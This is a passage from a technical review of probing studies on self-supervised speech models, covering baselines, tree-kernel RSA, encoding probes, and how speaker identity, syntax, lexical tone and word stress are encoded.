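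Comparing a trained network with an untrained one cannot show whether the trained one had to learn from speech. Some researchers therefore add a network trained on other sounds. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022), which compared wav2vec 2.0 with brain activity, included a version trained on recordings of acoustic scenes from the AudioSet collection, filtered to exclude speech and other human sounds such as laughter.

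De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, compared speech-trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 with untrained versions and with one trained only on acoustic scenes. A probe distinguished /l/ from /r/ with 62 to 71 percent accuracy in the untrained versions and 90 to 99 percent in all the trained ones, including the one trained on acoustic scenes. The improvement over the untrained baseline is therefore not enough to show that the network learned this distinction from speech.

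English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". In the same study, when a sound was halfway between /l/ and /r/, the networks trained on English speech favoured the consonant that English allows in that position. The two controls, the untrained network and the one trained on acoustic scenes, showed no such preference.

Martin and colleagues also used both controls. They tested whether HuBERT groups consonants by phoneme rather than by sound alone. The /p/ in "speak" lacks the puff of air of the /p/ in "peak" and sounds much like the /b/ in "beak". The versions of HuBERT trained on speech and on other audio both grouped these consonants by phoneme almost perfectly, while the random version scored lower but above chance. The two trained versions scored too close to the maximum to be compared.

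Martin and colleagues then reduced the activations to their strongest components, keeping 16 for the speech-trained and random networks and 8 for the network trained on other audio. The speech-trained network now did best. This suggests that learning from speech makes phoneme distinctions more prominent, though the network trained on other audio may have done worse partly because it had fewer components.

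Neither control helps when the network has learned something correlated with the property being probed. A probe can identify words from single frames of HuBERT with over 90 percent accuracy in the best layers, but the representations of any network that has learned phonemes will also carry a good deal of information about words. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) used a regression to predict each frame from its phoneme and the two neighbouring ones, then subtracted the prediction from the frame. Accuracy for words of three to six phonemes dropped substantially but stayed well above chance in the best layers, so those layers hold word information beyond the local sounds. The baselines also cannot show whether decodable information makes up much of a representation, a question that Shen and colleagues address with their encoding probe.

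### Later use of the recommendations

Researchers have followed the advice on baselines only in part. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) used two analysis methods and averaged activations over whole utterances, as the 2020 study recommends. Its baselines, though, were the number of words in the sentence and an unordered list of those words, rather than an untrained network. These are sensible choices for studying grammar, because long sentences tend to have deeper syntax trees and an untrained network hasn't learned to recognize words. But they don't show how much an untrained network's activations would reveal about the length and rhythm of an utterance. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) used a network trained on non-speech sounds as its baseline.

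The same problem occurs in research on text models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features meant to be interpretable. In many settings, the usual quality scores were similar for trained text models and models with random weights. Heap and colleagues call for routine randomised baselines, as the Tilburg group had done for speech five years earlier. Their result also shows that transformers need this baseline as well as recurrent networks, even though random transformer layers did not help the phoneme probe.

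The case for global analyses has weakened more. It rested mainly on recurrent networks, where the local probe gave nearly the same results for trained and random weights. Most speech models are now transformers. Averaging over an utterance also discards the timing of sounds, which matters for questions about stress, word boundaries or the influence of one word on the next.

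## Syntax, word identity and speaker identity in speech representations

A phoneme is a single label, so a simple classifier can try to predict it from a network's activations. Linguists usually describe a sentence's grammar with a tree, and a program complex enough to predict whole trees might reveal little about the network even if it succeeded. RSA only requires a measure of how similar two items are, so Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) extended it to trees in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*. They developed the method on text models, and the group later applied it to speech.

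### Counting the fragments that two trees share

The measure is a tree kernel, which counts the fragments that two syntax trees have in common. Each node in these trees stands for a phrase or a word class and branches into its parts. "The apple" is a noun phrase that branches into a determiner and a noun, which lead to the words "the" and "apple". A fragment is a connected piece of the tree that contains either all the branches below a node or none of them. "The apple" has six fragments. Two are a word with its class. The other four are the noun phrase branching into determiner and noun, with neither word attached, only "the", only "apple" or both.

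Long sentences have far too many fragments to list, so the kernel counts them recursively. For a node $n_1$ in one tree and a node $n_2$ in the other, it computes

$$C(n_1,n_2) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the nodes differ or branch differently} \\ \lambda & \text{if both are the same word class with the same word} \\ \lambda \prod_i \big(1 + C(c_{1i}, c_{2i})\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

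where $c_{1i}$ and $c_{2i}$ are the nodes at the end of the $i$-th branch. The kernel $K(T_1,T_2)$ is the sum of $C$ over all pairs of nodes. Dividing it by $\sqrt{K(T_1,T_1)\,K(T_2,T_2)}$ gives a similarity between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ all fragments count equally, and lower values give large fragments less weight.

Chrupała and Alishahi replaced every word in the English trees with the same placeholder, so that only structure counts. For example, the determiners and nouns match in "the apple" and "the red apple", but the first noun phrase has two branches and the second has three. With $\lambda = 1$, the phrases share 2 fragments, while the first has 6 and the second has 11, so their similarity is $2/\sqrt{66}$, or 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is 0.38. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 is stricter because a single extra adjective removes all the larger fragments that the two trees would otherwise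 share.

RSA then correlates the tree similarities with the similarities of the activation vectors. Because plain RSA can miss information that occupies a small part of the vectors, Chrupała and Alishahi added a trainable version, RSA-regress. It describes each sentence by its similarity to 200 reference sentences, once for the trees and once for the activation vectors. A linear regression then predicts the 200 tree similarities from the 200 vector similarities. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values for sentences not used to fit the regression.

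### A test on arithmetic

Chrupała and Alishahi first tried the method on an artificial language, because nobody knows in advance how much grammar a network trained on natural language represents. The language's expressions add and subtract digits modulo 10, so 3 + 7 gives 0 and ((6+2)−(3+7)) gives 8. One recurrent network learned to compute the value of an expression, and another learned to predict the depth of its tree. A third learned to rewrite the expression with the operators first, as in (−(+62)(+37)), which requires information about its whole structure. The table gives the networks' scores against the tree kernel with $\lambda = 0.5$.

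| Network | RSA | RSA-regress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Computes the value | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Predicts tree depth | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Rewrites the expression | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The rewriting network scores highest on both measures, as expected. But RSA-regress reaches 0.63 on a network with random weights, slightly higher than on the network that computes values. A score of 0.6 is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the structure of this language. Ordinary regression had the same weakness, predicting tree depth from the random network with a correlation of 0.80.

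The random network's negative RSA score is odd. Chrupała and Alishahi note that its vectors are similar for nearly all pairs of expressions, while the trees are dissimilar for nearly all pairs. But a uniform difference would not by itself make a correlation negative. They recommend measuring the effect of training as the rise from the random network's RSA score to the trained network's, here from −0.33 to 0.53. For RSA-regress, they advise against subtracting the two scores, because the regression may use quite different information from a trained network than from a random one.

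### Trees and text models

Chrupała and Alishahi then compared text models on 2,002 English sentences from sources such as blogs, emails and reviews, whose trees linguists had annotated by hand. InferSent is a recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT here is the large version with 24 layers, and the table shows results for its best layer. A bag of words records how often each word occurs in a sentence but not the order of the words.

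| Representation | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA, λ = 1 | RSA-regress, λ = 0.5 | RSA-regress, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BERT, untrained | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| BERT, trained | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Both trained models beat their untrained versions and the bag of words on every measure. BERT's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on the measure, and then declined.

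The bag-of-words score mattered most for the work on speech. Although the trees contain no words, a plain list of words predicts their similarity with a score of 0.50. Much of the structure can probably be inferred from the words. "Because" and "which" usually introduce a clause, "the" usually starts a noun phrase, and the number of words limits the size of the tree.

### Syntax in speech models

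*Wave to Syntax* applies the method to speech. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on audio might learn grammar because it helps the model reconstruct hidden stretches of speech. If "are" is hidden in "The authors of the book are French", for example, the model can reconstruct it better if it represents the plural subject "authors" as well as the neighbouring "book".

They analysed six speech models. Three are versions of wav2vec 2.0: the original, one fine-tuned (trained further) for speech recognition, and a larger fine-tuned one with 24 layers instead of 12. The others are HuBERT and two models trained with pictures, FaST-VGS and FaST-VGS+. BERT, a text model, served as a reference.

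Shen and colleagues used about 24,600 utterances from LibriSpeech audiobooks and 27,500 spoken captions from SpokenCOCO, with syntax trees from an automatic parser. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each utterance and ran two tests. The first used regression to predict the tree's depth, meaning its number of levels. The second was RSA-regress with the tree kernel, using $\lambda = 0.5$ and 200 reference sentences.

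Scores on both tests were highest in the middle to deep layers. In the models trained on audio alone, the scores then fell sharply, and for tree depth they returned to about the level of the first layer. BERT's scores were higher and varied less across layers. But on the tree kernel, the middle layers of the speech models came close to BERT, and the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 scored highest among the speech models.

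Shen and colleagues attribute the final drop to the training task. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 must identify the right unit of sound, which requires acoustic detail, whereas a speech recogniser's last layers must produce well-formed text. Results from the other models support this explanation. The drop was smaller after fine-tuning for speech recognition. It was absent in FaST-VGS, which has no audio prediction task, and present in FaST-VGS+, which has one.

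The evidence on size is less clear. The 24-layer model beat a 12-layer one that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned for the comparison, but it had also been fine-tuned on far more data. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, later found the same advantage for the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the related model WavLM. They also found the same peak in the middle of the network and drop at the end.

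Speech parsing, where a network transcribes a recording and links each word to the word it depends on, provides a practical test of the middle layers. In *When Can You Prune Your Network?*, Kabra, Lecouteux and Coavoux (2026) used the output of an intermediate layer instead of the top one and discarded the layers above it. The share of words with the right link and the right grammatical label hardly changed for Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin (61.8 percent with 24 layers, 61.3 with 21). It rose slightly for Slovenian (38.9 with 24 layers, 40.7 with 18) and French (53.3 with 16 layers, 54.2 with 11).

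These recordings are mostly spontaneous speech, which is harder to recognize than audiobooks, and the networks got about a third of the words wrong. Training on the parsing task changed all the remaining layers, so the result shows that a parser can work without the top layers. It doesn't show where the original network encodes syntax.

### How much of the score comes from words?

Shen and colleagues' main objection to their own findings was that a speech model that represented only the words in a sentence would also do well on both tests, for the same reason a bag of words does. They therefore compared the speech models with a bag of words built from the transcripts. For tree depth, the activations of the middle layers did better than the bag of words when the regression also received the number of words. From the overall comparison, they concluded that most of the syntactic information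 in these models is tied to words rather than abstract.

The comparison cannot settle whether the speech model represents grammar. The bag of words has the exact transcript, while the speech model has to recognise the words from sound, so an equal score is already an achievement for the speech model. Two predictors can also reach the same score using different information. A speech model that represented grammar well but confused many words might score no higher than the bag of words.

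Layer location does not help to separate syntax from word identity either, since both are found in the same layers. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used a probe to reconstruct the links between words from the activations of wav2vec 2.0 models trained on Dutch. The probe worked best on the seventh layer, where information about words was also mostly concentrated.

To separate grammar from vocabulary, He et al. synthesised 116,300 pairs of sentences that differ in one word or ending, such as "A spotlight worries Jason" and "A spotlight worry Jason". For each layer, a classifier predicted whether a sentence was acceptable from its average activation vector. For wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, accuracy reached over 90 percent on syntax, 80 to 90 percent on word endings, and about 60 percent on sentences that are grammatical but make no sense, such as "A hammer is used for boiling". Guessing would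 give 50 percent.

He and colleagues argue that the classifier must rely on grammar because the two sentences are otherwise identical, but that doesn't follow for a trained classifier. In one of their examples, "Even Suzanne has really joked around" is acceptable and "Even Suzanne has ever joked around" is not. If the other pairs for this rule follow the same pattern, the classifier only has to detect "ever". Agreement is a better test when both forms of the noun and both forms of the verb occur in acceptable sentences, because then neither word alone indicates whether a sentence is acceptable.

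Their results also conflict with *Wave to Syntax* on one point. The self-supervised models matched or beat the encoders of speech recognisers, whereas Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuning for recognition increased the scores. The comparisons differ, however, because Shen and colleagues compared the same kind of network with and without fine-tuning. He and colleagues also included the encoder from Whisper, where the decoder can do some of the grammatical processing instead.

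### The encoding probe

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen and colleagues reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from many features at once, a technique neuroscientists have long used on brain recordings. Researchers can then remove a set of features and measure how much worse the prediction becomes.

This also addresses a second weakness of decoding probes, whose scores do not show how much of the representation a feature accounts for. Suppose a network produced two numbers per frame. The first is 10 for /b/ and −10 for /p/, and the second is 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for another. A classifier can identify both the phoneme and the speaker perfectly, but if all four combinations are equally common, the speaker accounts for only 0.01 percent of the variance.

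Shen and colleagues used five sets of features:

| Set | Features of each frame |
|---|---|
| Acoustic | 25 measurements of the sound, including loudness, pitch, resonance frequencies and MFCCs |
| Phonetic | The probability of each speech sound at that moment, from an automatic tool |
| Speaker | Which of the speakers is talking |
| Syntactic | Part of speech and grammatical function of the word, its depth in the tree, its position in the utterance, the depth of the whole tree and the number of words |
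| Lexical | A 100-number embedding of the word from fastText, a text model that gives a word the same embedding in every sentence |

The probe is a ridge regression. If $f_i$ is the list of all features for frame $i$ and $h_i$ is the activation vector, it finds the weights $B$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - B f_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert B \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the weights small, which stops the regression from giving two closely related features large weights that cancel out. Shen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation and repeated this each time they removed a feature set.

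They measured the result on frames not used for fitting, by the unexplained variance

$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the squared error of the regression and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the squared error of always predicting the average activation vector. A UV of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a UV of 1 means that the features do not help at all.

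Suppose $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is 1,000 and the regression with all features leaves an error of 600, so the UV is 0.60. The error is 620 without the syntactic features, 660 without the lexical features, and 740 without either. The syntactic features then contribute 0.02 and the lexical features 0.06, but removing both raises the UV by 0.14. The 0.06 beyond their summed contributions is variance that either set can explain without the other, as one would expect of a noun's word class and the noun itself. A set's contribution is therefore only what it adds to all the others. If the syntactic features added nothing, syntax could be decodable only because the words are.

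For the speech models, the regression used about 230,000 frames from 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with at most 15 frames per utterance. Sampling different frames barely changed the results.

### Speaker identity

Shen and colleagues first ran ordinary decoding probes on single frames of wav2vec 2.0. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over speakers or phones (speech sounds as a listener would transcribe them) so that common ones do not dominate. Layer 0 is the input to the transformer.

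| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7 | 39.9 |
| 3 | 70.4 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| 9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| 11 | 64.3 | 43.3 |
| 12 | 94.5 | 46.3 |

At its best layer, the speaker probe reaches 94.5 percent accuracy and the phone probe 70.3 percent. The speaker result is high for a single frame, since always naming the most frequent speaker would be right about 0.4 percent of the time. The acoustic features of the same frames gave only 6.1 percent. Much of the speaker information probably comes from the rest of the utterance, which the transformer mixes into every frame.

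The encoding probe gives the opposite ranking. In every layer of wav2vec 2.0, removing the acoustic or phonetic features increased the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker labels did. After fine-tuning for speech recognition, the speaker labels contributed even less, and in the upper layers phonetic features contributed more and acoustic features less.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to identify speakers. From about the seventh layer of this model onward, removing the acoustic or phonetic features had almost no effect on the unexplained variance, while removing the speaker labels raised it close to 1. Yet a decoding probe could still recover phones from the top layers at well above baseline accuracy. The probe's results alone would not have revealed that phones account for a negligible part of these activations.

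This result may reflect the particular speakers more than voices in general. The model had learned to distinguish the speakers in the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech that supplied the frames for the probe. It could do this by giving all of a speaker's frames nearly the same vector, which speaker labels would predict almost perfectly. A different speaker identification model, trained on the VoxCeleb dataset, hardly differed from the original wav2vec 2.0 in the same test. Shen and colleagues suggest that this could be because the recordings were unfamiliar to the model or because it was fine-tuned differently.

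The small contribution of speaker identity in the original model also depends on how the speaker enters the regression. A speaker label can only shift the predicted activation vector by a fixed amount, whatever the phone. If a voice changes the vectors for /s/ in one direction and those for /a/ in another, a linear regression with separate speaker and phone predictors leaves that difference unexplained.

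Other evidence, however, suggests that these models represent voices and speech sounds largely separately. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that the directions in which speakers differ are nearly at right angles to those in which phones differ. In the example with two numbers per frame, setting the second number to zero would remove the speaker information without affecting the phoneme. Liu and colleagues used the same idea to remove speaker information from real activations, including those from speakers they had not used to find the directions.

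Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, extended this to versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. They averaged the vectors for each phone and for each of 40 speakers, then computed the main directions in which the averages differ. Removing the speaker directions preserved most of the variance between phones, regardless of the training or test language.

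Their decoding probes identified speakers best in layers 2 to 4 and less well in layers 5 to 9, a dip similar to the one in the table above. Results for the last layers varied between models. In the French model, these layers contained less information about the speaker than the layers of an untrained network, so the 94.5 percent in layer 12 does not generalize to every wav2vec 2.0 model.

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, trained small networks to divide each frame's activations into two parts. The first network compresses the activations into a short vector and minimises

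$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcription}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{information}}$$

where the second term is a penalty that grows with the amount of information kept about the original activations. The voice does not help with transcription, so training removes it to avoid the penalty. A second network then produces another short vector for a different task, such as identifying the speaker. It works alongside the first vector, so it gains nothing by storing the words again.

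Probes on the first vector could identify neither the speaker nor the speaker's gender better than chance. With HuBERT, transcription from the first vector had a word error rate of 41 percent, compared with 45 percent from the full activations. With wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned for recognition, the error rate rose from 6 percent to 12 percent, so removing speaker information also removed some detail useful for transcription. When the second vector was available, the system correctly identified which of 24 speakers was talking in 98 to 99 percent of recordings.

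Recognising words therefore requires little or no information about who is speaking, which fits the small speaker contribution in the fine-tuned recogniser. But because Mohebbi and colleagues changed only a copy of the activations and left the computation inside the speech model unchanged, their method does not show whether wav2vec 2.0 itself uses speaker information when it predicts hidden sounds. The encoding probe does not show this either, because it is purely observational.

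### Syntax beyond the words

In the second case study, Shen and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0, a version of it for speech recognition, and the 12-layer BERT. The decoding probes worked much better on BERT than on the speech models for both syntactic and lexical features. In the speech models, both kinds of feature were easiest to decode around layer 7.

The encoding probe then tested whether syntactic features explain anything in the models' representations that lexical features do not. In all three models, removing the syntactic features while keeping the lexical ones increased the unexplained variance, though removing the lexical features increased it more. Both sets of features contributed more in BERT than in the speech models, and more in the speech recogniser than in the original wav2vec 2.0. Shen and colleagues conclude that words alone do not account for the syntactic information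 in these models.

That answers the strong version of the objection to *Wave to Syntax*, but a weaker version remains because the syntactic features include the position of the word and the number of words in the utterance. *Wave to Syntax* used the number of words as a control because it carries little information about grammar. Both features are almost impossible to predict from a fastText embedding, with an $R^2$ of about 0.01 for each. A speech model that encoded how far into the utterance a frame is would therefore show a syntactic contribution without representing any grammar.

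The lexical features also represent the words incompletely. A linear classifier recovered the part of speech from the fastText embedding in only 63 percent of cases, although many words nearly always belong to the same class. Part-of-speech labels can therefore improve the reconstruction just by adding information about individual words that a linear regression cannot extract from the embedding. A separate feature for each word, as in a bag of words, would be a stricter control but would require many more features.

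The ranking of words above syntax is less certain than the finding that both contribute, because a more detailed feature set can explain more variance, whatever it describes. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical set from 100 numbers to 25, it kept on average about 57 percent of its contribution to wav2vec 2.0, and with 10 numbers about 29 percent. Having fewer inputs did not by itself cause the increases in the speaker experiments, since shuffling a set across frames had nearly the same effect as removing it. Shen and colleagues consider comparisons of one feature set across several models more reliable than comparisons between sets.

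The gap between BERT and wav2vec 2.0 is hard to interpret as a difference in grammatical knowledge. BERT's vectors represent words or pieces of words, while those of wav2vec 2.0 also have to represent the sound, so syntax could account for a smaller share of their variance even if wav2vec 2.0 handled grammar just as well. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that analysing single frames may also understate structure that extends over a whole sentence.

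A direct check would be to split the syntactic features into two groups, one with word position and sentence length and the other with part of speech, grammatical function and tree depth. If removing the second group still increased the unexplained variance when the regression had an entry for every word, the evidence that wav2vec 2.0 encodes grammar would be much stronger.

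## Tone, stress and the order of learning in models trained on audio alone

Writing records phonemes, words and word order at least roughly, so text models can learn about them too. But it leaves out most of what speakers do with pitch, loudness and timing, which many languages use to distinguish words. A network usually has to learn these features from sound.

More than 60 percent of the world's languages are thought to use lexical tone, in which pitch distinguishes words. The Mandarin syllable "ba" means "eight" with a high level pitch (Tone 1), "to pull" with a rising pitch (Tone 2), "to take" with a low or dipping pitch (Tone 3) and "father" with a falling pitch (Tone 4). Word stress makes one syllable more prominent than the others. English speakers stress the first syllable of the noun "subject" and the second syllable of the verb. The Dutch words "canon" (a cultural canon) and "kanon"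 (a gun) have the same phonemes but differ in stress.

Neither tone nor stress has a simple acoustic form. Stressed syllables tend to be longer, louder and higher in pitch, but slow speakers lengthen every syllable. A Tone 4 in a deep voice can be lower throughout than a Tone 3 in a high voice.

### Tone in models of tonal and non-tonal languages

Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, tested models based on wav2vec 2.0 that other researchers had trained on Mandarin, Cantonese, Vietnamese, English or French. They averaged each layer's activations over each syllable of Mandarin read aloud and trained a linear classifier to predict the syllable's tone from these averages.

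Some phoneme strings occur mostly with one tone, so a classifier could guess the tone from the phonemes. To prevent this, the group kept every phoneme string in the test data out of the classifier's training data. They also trained classifiers on the pitch contour, on MFCCs, and on activations from a Chinese version of BERT. The BERT activations show how well one can guess tones from text alone.

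Every layer of every speech model, including the English and French ones, beat all three. Models trained on tonal languages did better overall, especially in the last layers, where accuracy fell substantially for the English and French models but much less for the tonal-language models.

The scores probably understate what the models represent, because the labels give each syllable's dictionary tone. When one Tone 3 syllable follows another, speakers pronounce the first with Tone 2, so a classifier that correctly detects the rising pitch is marked wrong.

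Training on one tonal language did not necessarily help a model with another. On Vietnamese recordings, the Cantonese model did slightly better than the English one, but the Mandarin model did only about as well. Shen and colleagues think this is because Vietnamese tones also depend on voice quality, such as creakiness, while Mandarin tones depend mainly on pitch.

The comparison is complicated by unequal training data, since the Vietnamese model was trained on 13,000 hours and the Mandarin and English models on about 1,000. Gubian and colleagues repeated the test with many of the same models, an untrained baseline and recordings of Thai. Models again did best on the language they were trained on, but the advantage was modest and appeared only from about layers 4 to 6. It was largest for Vietnamese, possibly because of the extra data. Tones were nearly always harder to decode than phones,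 even though the classifier chose among only four to six tones but at least 38 phones.

Fine-tuning for speech recognition made tone easier to decode from the Mandarin and Vietnamese models and harder to decode from the English one. A Mandarin recogniser needs the tone to choose the right character for "ba", but an English recogniser can discard it. Fine-tuning similarly reduces information about the speaker.

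### Do the models perceive tone as people do?

To compare models with human listeners, Shen and colleagues trained two new models, one on about 710 hours of English and the other on about 710 hours of Mandarin. Non-native listeners often confuse Tone 2 with Tone 3 and Tone 1 with Tone 4. The English model fell furthest behind the Mandarin model on these two pairs, which roughly matches the human pattern.

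The evidence for consonants is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. English speakers tend to hear the Mandarin consonants within each of these groups as one sound: "ch", "zh" and "q"; "s", "z" and "c"; and "sh" and "x". A model that resembled English listeners should have trouble distinguishing the consonants within each group. The two models had similar accuracy on the first two groups and differed only on "sh" and "x".

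Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) ran a harder test in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*. Mandarin speakers begin Tone 3 at a higher pitch after a syllable that ends high, which makes it more like Tone 4. Listeners compensate for this, so they tend to report Tone 3 for an ambiguous syllable after a high ending and Tone 4 after a low one.

Kirby and colleagues changed the pitch of real syllables in 14 steps from Tone 4 to Tone 3 and measured whether the activations for each step were more like those for the Tone 4 endpoint or the Tone 3 endpoint. No layer of a Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 without fine-tuning showed the shift that the preceding tone causes in listeners. A version fine-tuned for speech recognition showed a small shift in its later layers.

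Yet linear probes on these models distinguished natural Tone 3 and Tone 4 syllables with up to 99 percent accuracy. Context had some effect on how the probes classified the altered syllables, but when a syllable was presented alone, their classifications did not switch from one tone to the other along the series as people's do. The probes were trained on syllables in whole utterances, so the isolated syllables may have been too unfamiliar. Still, near-perfect decoding of tone does not guarantee that a model handles pitch as a listener does.

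A probe also cannot show whether tone is prominent in the activations. In *Prosodic ABX*, Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a version of the ABX task in which A and B come from the same speaker and differ only in tone, stress or pitch accent, the pitch pattern that distinguishes some Japanese words. X comes from another speaker and matches A. They compared people with the best layer of each of 17 speech models.

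| Contrast | Human errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin tone | 2% | 5% for the best model |
| Japanese pitch accent | 9% | 19% for the best model |
| English stress | 29% | 26% for the worst model |

Guessing would give 50 percent errors, and MFCCs and spectrograms did much worse than the models. The English result doesn't mean that the models have mastered stress. People and models had trouble with the same words, and both did best on words such as "project" and "conduct", where the unstressed vowel weakens. The two pronunciations of these words differ in a vowel as well as in stress. The English set also has only 15 pairs.

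Layer 15 of a large HuBERT trained on Mandarin was within 0.4 percentage points of the best result in all three languages. A model can evidently become sensitive to the stress and pitch patterns of English and Japanese without being trained on either language.

### Word stress in five languages

In *Word stress in self-supervised speech models*, Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2025) studied two-syllable words in short sentences read aloud by volunteers. They used XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 128 languages, and averaged its activations over each vowel. A small neural network then classified the vowel as stressed or unstressed.

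Of the four transformer layers tested, layer 17 gave the classifier its best results in all five languages. With that layer, it did far better than classifiers given the vowel's length, loudness, pitch and other acoustic measurements. Part of this advantage may come from context, because a vowel counts as long or loud relative to its neighbours, and the acoustic measurements covered only the vowel itself.

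Dutch, English and German have variable stress, and Bentum and colleagues looked up the stressed syllable in a dictionary. Hungarian has fixed stress on the first syllable. Polish usually stresses the second-to-last syllable, which is also the first in a two-syllable word. Every Polish and Hungarian word in the data therefore had the same label.

This matters because a classifier could get the answer right just by detecting the start of a word. The study scored classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. If a fraction $p$ of the words have first-syllable stress, always calling the first vowel stressed and the second unstressed scores $2p - 1$:

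| Language | Words with first-syllable stress | Score from position alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 75% | 0.50 |
| English | 82% | 0.64 |
| German | 84% | 0.68 |
| Polish | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hungarian | 100% | 1.00 |

Bentum and colleagues acknowledge that word boundaries could be a confound in the languages with fixed stress. For Polish and Hungarian, the experiment cannot distinguish stress from position at all. Position could also account for a good part of the score in the other three languages.

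Classifiers did much worse when tested on languages they weren't trained on, though the drop was smaller in the deepest layer. In layer 17, the scores across languages separated Polish and Hungarian from the other three, as Bentum and colleagues had predicted from the different roles of stress in the two groups. But the labels could produce the same result, since a classifier that had learned to detect the first vowel of a Polish word would probably also work on Hungarian.

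### What training on Dutch adds

The tone and stress results leave open how much a model gains from training on a particular language. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025), De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 831 hours of Dutch conversations, interviews, news, audiobooks and short sentences read aloud. They compared it with three models of the same architecture: one trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, one on 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages, and one on 600 hours of acoustic scenes without speech.

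After fine-tuning all four on 78 hours of transcribed Dutch, they measured the percentage of words each got wrong:

| Test recordings | Dutch | Multilingual | English | Non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech from the fine-tuning corpus | 10.4 | 12.7 | 21.5 | 43.5 |
| Audiobooks | 15.4 | 23.1 | 32.3 | 58.6 |
| Short read sentences | 21.0 | 34.2 | 47.9 | 78.4 |
| News and telephone speech | 25.2 | 37.2 | 53.1 | 75.7 |
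| Face-to-face conversation | 65.6 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 94.9 |

The multilingual model did worse than the Dutch one, although its training data included 4,500 hours of Dutch, more than five times as much as the Dutch model's. Those hours were parliamentary debates, while the Dutch model's training data came partly from the same collections as the first three test sets. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of language from the effects of speaking style and recording conditions. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest this explains why the Dutch model's advantage in their analyses was generally larger on conversations than on audiobooks.

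Whether the models' activations also showed an advantage depended on the method:

| Measure | Fitted to labels? | Advantage of the Dutch model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone probe | Yes | Clear |
| Phone clusters after LDA | Yes | Clear |
| Phone clusters after PCA | No | Slight or unclear |
| Phone ABX | No | Slight or unclear |
| Word clusters after LDA | Yes | Clear |
| Word clusters after PCA | No | Clear |
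| RSA with text embeddings of words | No | Clear |

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which activations vary most, regardless of category. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses labels to find directions that separate the categories. Suppose a network produces two numbers per vowel. The first varies between −10 and 10 for reasons unrelated to the vowel's identity, and the second is about 1 for the vowel in Dutch "huis" and about −1 for a similar vowel. When reducing these to one dimension, PCA keeps the first number and mixes the vowels, while LDA keeps the second and separates them. ABX compares complete vectors, so the first number dominates that comparison too.

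After either reduction, de Heer Kloots and colleagues calculated a silhouette score. For each recording it compares $a$, the average distance to others in the same category, with $b$, the average distance to the nearest other category:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 5, the score is 0.8. If the categories overlap completely, $a$ and $b$ are about equal and the score is close to 0. A negative score means the recording is closer to another category than to its own.

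The results suggest that the Dutch model's knowledge specific to Dutch phones occupies a small part of its activations, whereas word identity is prominent. They may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Juliette Millet and Ewan Dunbar, who compared distances between activations, had found that training language had little influence on how wav2vec 2.0 distinguishes native and foreign phonemes. Studies that used trained classifiers, including the tone study, did find an advantage for the training language.

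### Nine levels of structure in six Dutch models

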